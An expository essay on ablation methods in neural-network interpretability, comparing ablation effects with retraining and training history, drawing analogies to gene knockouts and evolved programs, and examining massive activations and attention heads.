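Resampling does twice as much harm as mean ablation in this example because it adds the variation from another input, which gives later layers a false signal instead of no signal.

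Zeroing a nearly constant feature is far more harmful than either of the other ablations. The mean of the largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B was about 18 times its standard deviation, so by these formulas zeroing it would do about 330 times as much harm as replacing it with its mean. Real layers aren't this simple, and RMSNorm removes much of the variation, but the formulas show why zeroing a feature can ruin a model even when replacing it with its mean does no harm.

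*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends mean and resampling ablation because they leave the constant part in place, so a researcher can study one task without also disabling general language processing. This also makes them unsuitable for testing whether a network relies on a constant, because mean ablation should give a near-zero D for both a useless feature and a vital constant.

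*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) replaces a component with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. Zero and the mean are both constants, so the resulting D should be no larger than the D from zero or mean ablation, apart from errors in estimating the constant. This D measures how much the loss rises when the component is held at its best fixed value instead of being allowed to vary.

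Zeroing a component may also give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried to cut a model down to the parts needed for one task, and had to keep more components when it zeroed the rest than when it replaced them with their mean values. Some of the extra components probably had nothing to do with the task and were needed only because zeroing them disturbed other layers. Zeroing can also make part of a feature's role seem necessary when it isn't. For example, zeroing OpenCLIP's register neurons lowered the model's accuracy, but moving their activity to an extra token did not.

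Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured one such disturbance by removing an attention head in a small language model and looking at the tokens where it contributed most. The divisor in the final LayerNorm shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zeroing. A smaller divisor enlarges every other contribution to the output. Zeroing another head sometimes raised the score of the correct next token, even though the head had been adding to that score. D can therefore have the wrong sign on individual tokens as a measure of the value of the head's contribution.

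The same ablation can also be stronger on some inputs than on others. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) studied language models that judge whether statements are true. They paired each true statement with an otherwise identical false one. They then placed every possible replacement for a neuron's value on a scale where 1 is its normal value for a statement, −1 is its value for the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between the two.

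Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on a false one. On a scale centered at their midpoint, 2, the true statement is at 1 and the false one is at −1. Replacing the neuron's value with 2 puts both statements at 0, which removes the distinction. Zeroing the neuron also removes the distinction, but it puts both statements at −2, beyond the normal value for a false one. This gives the later layers a stronger signal of falsehood for both statements.

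*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that a wide range of interventions, not only zeroing, often produce internal states outside the network's natural range. This doesn't always matter, since the difference may not affect later layers. A more troublesome possibility is that replacing part of a network's activity can change the output through a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. Makelov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, which *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) also describes, but researchers dispute how common it is.

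### Compensation within a forward pass

D may be near zero even if a part contributes a lot to the intact network's output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements, such as which sport a player is known for. They first measured how much each layer adds directly to the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

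For most layers and prompts, the top answer's score fell by less than the ablated layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost an input. Ablating the 18th attention layer made the 20th contribute more than usual. Some of the late MLPs normally lower the top answer's score, and after the ablation they lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

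Wang and colleagues saw similar compensation in GPT-2 in 2022 and suggested that dropout caused it. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, so it could make the network better at working with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues' model was trained without dropout, which shows that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still contribute in GPT-2.

Rushing and Nanda later found self-repair on ordinary text when they ablated single attention heads in several families of models. The repair was incomplete and erratic. Later parts of the model compensated little or not at all for some heads, and on some tokens they overcompensated, so that ablating the head raised the correct token's score.

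Rushing and Nanda found that LayerNorm causes some of the compensation seen when a head is removed, even if no other component behaves differently. Suppose the correct token has a score of 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but it also makes the final vector slightly shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number. If this scales everything up by 2%, the score becomes 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that LayerNorm makes up for around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but warned that the figure is rough.

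Other components can compensate for an ablation by doing what they always do, rather than by responding to the damage. Suppose one component adds 1 to a score and a later one always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the first added, so together they add 0.3. Ablating the first component also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3, as if the network had repaired 0.7 of the harm.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general comes from components that always oppose an earlier signal. Such a component should change in proportion to the signal, whereas one that switches on only in response to damage should stay at its usual level until the damage reaches some threshold. In four language models, they varied the strength of one or two neurons that together carried just over half of the model's judgement about truth. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 changed roughly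 linearly, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the responses at intermediate strengths fairly well.

This is good evidence against a sudden switch in these cases. It is weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because the team chose directions associated with words for truth and falsity and tested mostly one kind of task. They also checked the circuit in GPT-2 where Wang and colleagues had found backup heads, and seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the same rule.

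*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* gives a reason to expect such opposition in ordinary use. In it, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream when nothing is ablated. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous one had written, with typical cosine similarities between −0.3 and −0.15. The pattern was absent from untrained models and from GPT-2. Because researchers first noticed backup heads in GPT-2, cancellation between neighbouring layers can't explain every case of self-repair.

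*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found signs of more than one process. The researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text, one after another. Heads that normally suppress copying gradually stopped doing so, which fits a standing opposition to the retrieval heads. Backup heads contributed more after the removal, but not when the researchers cut only the retrieval heads' direct connections to them, so their response must depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

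Ablating one component at a time can miss its backups. If two parts can each do the same job, removing either one gives a D of zero, and only removing both shows that the network needs the job done. The yeast pump was in this state just after its gene duplicated, when either copy could replace the other. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested whether a ranking of GPT-2's attention heads could pick out eight known backups. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone placed a backup above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time, barely better than chance. When the researchers first removed the three main heads and ranked the rest by how much their importance grew, the figure was 94%.

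It is unclear why models compensate for ablation at all. As McGrath and colleagues point out, a model in use never has a layer missing, so backup looks like a waste of parameters. They speculate that updates occasionally break components during training, which would make redundancy useful at that stage. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the residual stream holds a draft answer and each layer corrects the errors that remain in it. A later head would then do a job only if no earlier head had done it. However, they also note that some basic kinds of head do not seem to have backups, which is evidence against this explanation. The part of self-repair that comes from LayerNorm, at least, seems to be a by-product.

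### Mutants and knockdowns

Geneticists have found that two ways of disabling the same gene can have very different effects. A mutant zebrafish has a broken version of the gene from the start. In a knockdown, the gene is intact, but researchers inject the embryo with a molecule, usually a morpholino, that temporarily blocks the gene's product. Knockdowns often cause defects that mutants lack. *Systematic genome editing of the genes on zebrafish Chromosome 1 by CRISPR/Cas9* gives the example of *dpy30*. Knockdowns of this gene had shown defects in blood cell formation, but a mutant developed blood cells with no obvious problem.

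One explanation is that morpholinos are toxic or block genes other than their target. The other is genetic compensation, in which the mutant makes up for the missing gene by changing the activity of others. El-Brolosy and Stainier (2017), in *Genetic compensation*, trace the recent interest in this idea to a study of *egfl7*, a gene involved in blood vessel development. In that study, Rossi and colleagues (2015) found compensation in fish with a mutation in the gene but not in knockdowns.

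Injecting the morpholino into mutants helps to separate the two explanations. If the morpholino does harm only by hitting the wrong targets, it should harm mutants as much as normal fish. *tmem33 is essential for VEGF-mediated endothelial calcium oscillations and angiogenesis* reports this test for another gene. Knockdown disrupted blood vessel growth, but mutants developed normally and survived to adulthood. Arteries grew longer in mutants given the morpholino than in other injected fish. At least part of the harm in normal fish must therefore have come from losing the gene's product, and the mutants had some way of doing without it.

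When a mutation makes the cell destroy a gene's faulty RNA copies, the process that destroys them can also activate related genes, which can compensate for the mutated one. *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* describes evidence for this in several zebrafish genes, but adds that the response is inconsistent and can appear in older mutants but not in younger ones.

The results look like a high D and an R near zero, because suddenly blocking the gene's product does harm but growing up without the gene does not. The mechanism of genetic compensation, though, is closer to self-repair in a network than to retraining. Just as an ablated network still has all its other weights, the mutant still has all its other genes, and it changes how active those genes are. A lineage that evolved without the gene would be a closer biological counterpart to retraining. In both fish and networks,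 a mild effect from a deletion may mean that something else has taken over, so it doesn't show that the deleted part does nothing when present.

### When present dependence is enough

An engineer could reply that a feature's history matters little, because two networks with the same weights produce the same outputs, whatever happened during training. Anyone who wants to run, shrink, edit or explain a particular network is working with its weights, and an ablation tests those directly.

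Some uses of ablation do not depend on how a part of the network originated. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) removed parts of small language models to find out which would be risky to cut when compressing them. That task concerns only the finished network, as does tracing which parts produce a given answer. Rushing and Nanda add that such work usually needs only to separate important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so incomplete self-repair, in which other parts partly compensate for a removed one, seldom changes which group a part falls into, although borderline cases may end up in the wrong one.

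When an engineer uses ablation to plan a change to a model, the ablation has to resemble the planned change. Someone who wants to store massive activations as fixed numbers should test the plan with mean ablation, because the plan would wrongly look hopeless if the activations were set to zero. If the engineer can continue training after the change, D will usually overstate the eventual loss in performance, as it does for LayerNorm in GPT-2.

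D is a poor guide to designing the next network. In Tian's networks with whole-sequence normalisation, an architect relying on ablation would have kept blocks that a newly trained network could almost do without. Deciding which blocks to keep requires R. Similarly, designers have built models without massive activations, a feature on which existing models depend completely.

Researchers who explain how networks work also need more than D to generalise. All five networks that Nanda and colleagues trained added by rotating numbers around a circle, but only one needed frequency 14. Ablating the main network's frequencies supports the claim that it adds by rotation, but can't rule out the claim that modular addition needs frequency 14. Training more networks can rule that out, but doesn't show why a feature appears when it does. To predict whether a different optimiser or a longer training run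 will produce massive activations, researchers need to know what causes them, and a network can depend on them just as heavily whatever the cause.

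## What training history adds

Researchers need a record of training, or further training, to answer three questions about a feature's history:

| Question | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| Did the feature exist before the network used it? | Measure it at successive checkpoints and ablate it at the same checkpoints |
| Did training modify it after the use began? | Compare its weights across checkpoints, or move them from one checkpoint to another |
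| Does the loss maintain it now? | Remove it, continue training and see whether it comes back |

Researchers can also suppress a feature for only part of training, which can show when the rest of the network depends on it. Suppressing it throughout training gives the retraining gap, R.

### A lineage without gaps

Biologists rarely have a complete record of how a trait evolved, because intermediate forms die out and few leave fossils. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) got one in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* by evolving computer programs. Each program is a loop of instructions that copies itself, with random errors, and competes with the others for the energy it needs to run. A program gets extra energy if it performs any of nine logic functions on strings of ones and zeros. The hardest, EQU, outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. Only one of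 the 26 available instructions performs logic, and a program has to use it at least five times to compute EQU.

The ancestor could copy itself but performed none of the functions. In the population the team studied most closely, EQU first appeared after 111 mutational steps, in a program of 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each instruction in turn with a blank, and 35 of the replacements destroyed EQU. Of those 35 instructions, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. Mutation had put 26 of the 35 in place before any program in the lineage performed EQU, and most of the rest came from the ancestor. This is the same kind of exaptation as in feathers, except that many of the instructions also kept their earlier functions.

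One part, the mutation just before EQU, had no use at first. It disabled a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this genotype, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU, and EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation. The harmful mutation fits the bottom row of Gould and Vrba's table, since selection had not favoured it for anything before it became indispensable. It is a weak example, though, because it was useless for only one step, and selection has not yet favoured any mutation when it first arises, including those behind ordinary adaptations.

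Lenski and colleagues then changed the rewards:

| Functions that earned energy | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered every way of withholding rewards for one or two of the simpler functions, and EQU evolved at least once in each case. No particular simpler function was necessary, but EQU never appeared without rewards for any of them. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more genotypes on average, about 21 million against 12 million, so lack of opportunity doesn't explain their failure. Blanking out instructions in a finished program could not have revealed that EQU depended on earlier rewards for simpler functions.

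The researchers anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding functions that EQU could build on, and replied that evolutionary theory requires such intermediate steps. The experiment shows that reuse can be essential to the origin of a complex feature, but how often it is essential elsewhere depends on whether useful intermediate steps exist.

### Saphra's proposal

Researchers can save a network's weights as often as they like during training and restart from any saved point. In her essay for The Gradient, Saphra asks them to routinely repeat any analysis of a finished model on several earlier checkpoints. A structure in the finished model may have lost its original function, like the human tailbone. Other structures may have depended on it to develop, or it may have held back a competing structure as it grew. It may also be a side effect of training.

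She gives an example from her own work. Her team trained text classifiers from different random starts and found that they fell into clusters that handled new data differently. The team suspected that training could get stuck in either cluster, but one cluster might have contained slower runs that would have joined the other with more training. Earlier checkpoints showed that the models most typical of each cluster became more firmly part of it over time, although some others moved to the better one.

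Saphra doesn't claim that observing training is enough. Causal claims need interventions, and some claims need no history, since people understood the function of eyes long before they knew how eyes evolved.

### Suppressing attention to syntax

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues made such an intervention in a study of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations; one may link nouns to their adjectives, and another verbs to their objects. The team found that this syntactic attention appears abruptly, during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Scores on a test of English grammar start to climb soon afterwards.

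To control it, they added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(i, j)

Here L₀ is the ordinary loss, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically related words, i and j. A positive λ penalises attention between such words and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. Lower is better for the loss and higher is better for the other scores.

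| Syntactic attention | Loss | General language tasks | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppressing syntactic attention with a penalty throughout training made BERT worse at everything, so nothing else it could learn fully replaced that attention. But the experiment may overstate the importance of grammar, because the penalty makes a word's grammatical neighbours harder to use for any purpose. Those neighbours are often the best clues to the word for non-grammatical reasons too.

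The effect of suppressing syntactic attention depended on timing. Brief suppression at the start did no harm, and its small benefit faded with longer training. At around 6,000 steps, models under suppression learned an alternative strategy. If the penalty lasted well beyond that point, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came, even after the penalty ended. Models did worst when the penalty ended in the middle of the change. What a network has already learned can therefore determine whether a structure develops later.

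Chen and colleagues considered whether syntactic attention might be a spandrel. They also warn that a network could fail without a vestige because the vestige is so entangled with parts that produce information and then cancel it. Massive activations, which late layers cancel, could be an example. Syntactic attention looks like an adaptation, because it appeared as the loss fell and training without it went badly. Grammar scores rose only after a delay, but this is consistent with adaptation because the structure could already have been helping with easier predictions.

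### Heads that change what they do

The attention heads that help language models learn a task from examples in the prompt change more clearly during training. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A function-vector head produces a compact representation of the task. Adding this representation to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

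Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tracked induction heads and function-vector heads during the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out behaving like induction heads, but no heads changed in the other direction.

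In the finished models, replacing the outputs of function-vector heads with their averages greatly reduced accuracy on tasks learned from examples. In models with more than a billion parameters, doing the same to induction heads, while sparing the strongest function-vector heads, did about as little harm as doing it to random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. This doesn't explain the function-vector heads that never behaved like induction heads. Alternatively, the heads that seem to switch may perform both roles, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention becomes more varied. But then function-vector heads with no sign of induction should matter less than they do. Removing induction heads during training would be a good test of the stepping-stone idea, which they leave to future work.

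This changes what the heads do, but it may not be an exaptation. A head is a fixed slot in the architecture, and training could have overwritten its weights without reusing anything. The heads' job may also not have changed much, because accuracy on these tasks began to rise when the induction heads appeared. If so, training replaced a simpler mechanism with a better one for the same job.

### One layer, two strategies

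Moving weights between checkpoints can show whether a structure stayed the same. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) did this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, using a small transformer with two attention layers. The model is given two labeled pictures of handwritten characters and has to label a third. One of the first two always belongs to the same class as the third, and each class keeps its label throughout training. The model can therefore find the matching picture and copy its label, or it can learn each class's label during training and pick the right one from the two shown.

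The model first learned to copy the label of the matching picture, then gradually switched to remembered labels. Under both strategies, second-layer heads attend to the correct label and copy it to the output. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token, which ties each label to its picture, to having each token attend to itself.

The researchers put the second layer's final weights into every earlier checkpoint. Except at the very beginning of training, each checkpoint behaved just as it had with its own second layer. When they instead froze the first layer at a given checkpoint, the model's behaviour stopped changing from then on. The second layer had become part of a new strategy with hardly any modification. Such reuse seemed unlikely in a network that is still training, but it was possible here because the first layer adjusted instead.

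It isn't clear which strategy reused structure from the other. On data where only copying worked, the model learned very slowly unless the researchers gave it the finished second layer from the ordinary run. That layer may have helped because of the earlier copying phase in that run, so they also tried second layers from a model trained on data where only remembered labels worked. These helped too, but only if they came from a middle stretch of training, between roughly 10 and 32 million sequences. The second layer seems to have suited both strategies from early on and later stopped supporting one of them. This is a change of use, but neither use began as a by-product, since both strategies lower the loss.

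The finished model still depends on its first layer. On a test of remembered labels, where chance is 50%, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 59.3% when the researchers removed the first layer's influence on the second layer's values, and to 57.5% when they removed its influence on the keys. D is therefore high, even though a model with only one layer can learn the same strategy. The two strategies' shared history offers an explanation for this that ablation and retraining could not have provided.

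Singh and colleagues could also change which strategy lasted. When the matching picture was identical to the third picture, rather than another example of the same character, copying became as good as remembering, and the model kept it. Whether the loss maintains a strategy can therefore depend on a small detail of the data.

### Plotting size against dependence

None of these studies shows a by-product coming into use. For massive activations and high-norm tokens, researchers could look for this by measuring the feature's magnitude, M(t), and the network's dependence on it, D(t), at each checkpoint t. They would measure D(t) by ablating the feature.

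| What the curves do | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| M rises well before D | The feature came first and the network co-opted it |
| M and D rise together | Adaptation, or co-option too fast for the checkpoints to show |
| D rises while M is still small | The use came early and training enlarged the feature for it |
| M rises and D stays near zero | Nothing uses the feature, or other parts cover for its loss |

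Fast co-option is a serious problem for the test. In the toy model with a constant channel of 10, dependence reaches 90% of its final value after five steps. Real features can change quickly too. *Copying Before Suppression (2026)* traced a head that stops a 160-million-parameter language model from repeating a name. The head gave the repeated name less than 1% of its attention at one checkpoint and 85% a thousand steps later. To see what happened in between, researchers would have to restart training from the earlier checkpoint and save the weights every few steps.

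Timing also matters, since a by-product that appears early in training is more likely to become indispensable than an identical one that appears late. If the toy model's channel appeared only after 3,460 steps, the bias would already have halved the error ten times and would supply 99.9% of the offset, so the model would barely use the channel.

Even with enough checkpoints, D can be misleading. An untrained language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, which is no better than guessing, so ablating a feature barely raises the loss. D therefore starts low even for a feature that training builds for its use. Dividing D(t) by the total improvement in loss so far would partly correct for this. An overall D also misses a change of use, because a feature that moves from one task to another is useful throughout. Detecting the change requires measuring D separately for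 each task.

For massive activations, mean ablation would hide reliance on a constant, so the test needs zero ablation. It should also hold the RMSNorm divisor at its pre-ablation value to separate use from compensation. A spike's raw size is a poor guide to its importance, so a better choice for M would be the spike's share of the squared length of its token's activation vector, which levels off once the spike dominates that vector.

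*Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers (2026)* reports two such curves for attention heads. Every 300 steps, the researchers measured how strongly each head's attention picked out the token that should come next, and how much accuracy fell when they replaced the head's output with its average. In all three runs, the fall in accuracy passed its threshold at step 1,200 and the attention measure passed its own at step 1,500. This order is weak evidence that dependence came first, because the two measures peaked in different heads and the crossing times depend on where the researchers set the thresholds. A test of co-option needs both curves for the same component.

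### The curves so far for massive activations

No published study appears to have plotted both curves for massive activations or high-norm tokens, but the magnitude curve for massive activations is well documented. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon et al., 2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. Massive activations were absent before training. In the middle layers, the ratio rose until training ended, reaching as much as 2,350 in a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 3,200 in one with 12 billion. In the first and last few layers, it usually peaked early and then declined.

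These spikes therefore develop during training, unlike the position cues from the causal mask, which are present from the start. A simple formula fits the curves very well, but a smooth rise in magnitude is compatible with either history. The only published curve for high-norm tokens shows only magnitude, so it too is compatible with either history.

*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes (2026)* provides indirect evidence that large first-token vectors are not purely a by-product. The researchers trained models of the same design as a small Pythia, with and without a gate on the output of attention. In the ordinary model, attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and late layers, and that token's vector became unusually large. The gate greatly weakened both effects, and attention to the first token stayed much lower throughout training. If large vectors formed whether or not attention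 had a use for them, they should have developed in the gated model too. But the gate also changes the gradients, so it might suppress a by-product as well as attention's use for it.

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported contrary evidence from small networks in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*. They found massive activations in several architectures, including some that are not transformers. In the small networks, these activations grew long after accuracy on ordinary inputs had levelled off, together with resistance to adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an input designed to cause a mistake). Yet zeroing the four largest activations in a small trained language model cut its accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones did not change it.

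The network had apparently reached roughly its final accuracy before these activations became large, and then came to depend on them. We would expect this if the activations became entrenched without ever improving accuracy, as pairing did in steroid receptors. The evidence is only suggestive, because the loss can keep falling after accuracy levels off, and zeroing an extreme value also disturbs normalisation. Fahradyan and colleagues ablated only finished networks, so their results don't show when the dependence began.

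Their own explanation is that massive activations simplify the network's response to small changes in its input. A typical neuron switches on or off where w · x + b = 0, and the distance of a vector x from that boundary is

|w · x + b| / ‖w‖

If one channel of x is huge, x usually lies far from these boundaries, and a small change to the input flips few neurons. This could explain the robustness, but not why training produced the activations, because the loss did not reward resistance to attacks. Robustness would then be a lucky benefit, like the fruit flies' size in Godfrey-Smith's example. Fahradyan and colleagues say they don't know why the activations emerge.

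The ablation needed to draw the dependence curve already exists. In LLaMA3 8B, *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs (2025)* deleted what an early feed-forward block adds to the first token, which removed both the spike and the attention sinks. Someone could repeat this at every Pythia checkpoint, with some changes. The 410-million-parameter Pythia builds its spikes in more than one stage, so the ablation would have to cover every stage. It would also have to cover more than the first token, because Fahradyan and colleagues found massive activations on every token in Pythia.

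### Whether the loss maintains a spike

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) combined training history with interventions to study how spikes keep their size. It found that the channels carrying a sink differ between random starts but settle early in each run. With longer training, the surrounding channels shrink and a few redundant carriers remain. Which channels carry the sink is therefore partly an accident of the run, like which frequencies a network uses for modular addition. Because the carriers are redundant, researchers would have to ablate them together to measure D.

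McClendon and colleagues explain the rise and peak in size as a balance between weight decay and growth under AdamW, a common optimiser that rescales the step for each weight. This weakens a natural argument that a feature must be important to the loss if it survives weight decay. With full rescaling, the update is

w ← w − η(sign(g) + λw)

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to w. If g always pushes the weight in the same direction, the two terms balance when the size of w reaches 1/λ. With λ at 0.1, that is 10, however gentle the slope. A feature can therefore resist decay for a whole training run even though losing it would hardly raise the loss.

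Removing the feature and continuing training is more informative, as long as training continues for long enough. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations (2026)* shows why in a simplified model. After an intervention reduces the model's reliance on one input feature, training quickly recovers most of the lost performance, partly by rebuilding that reliance and partly by relying more on correlated features. The model returns to its original reliance only later, in a much slower phase. Someone who stopped training between the two phases would see nearly normal performance and less reliance on the feature, and might wrongly conclude that the loss did not favour using it.
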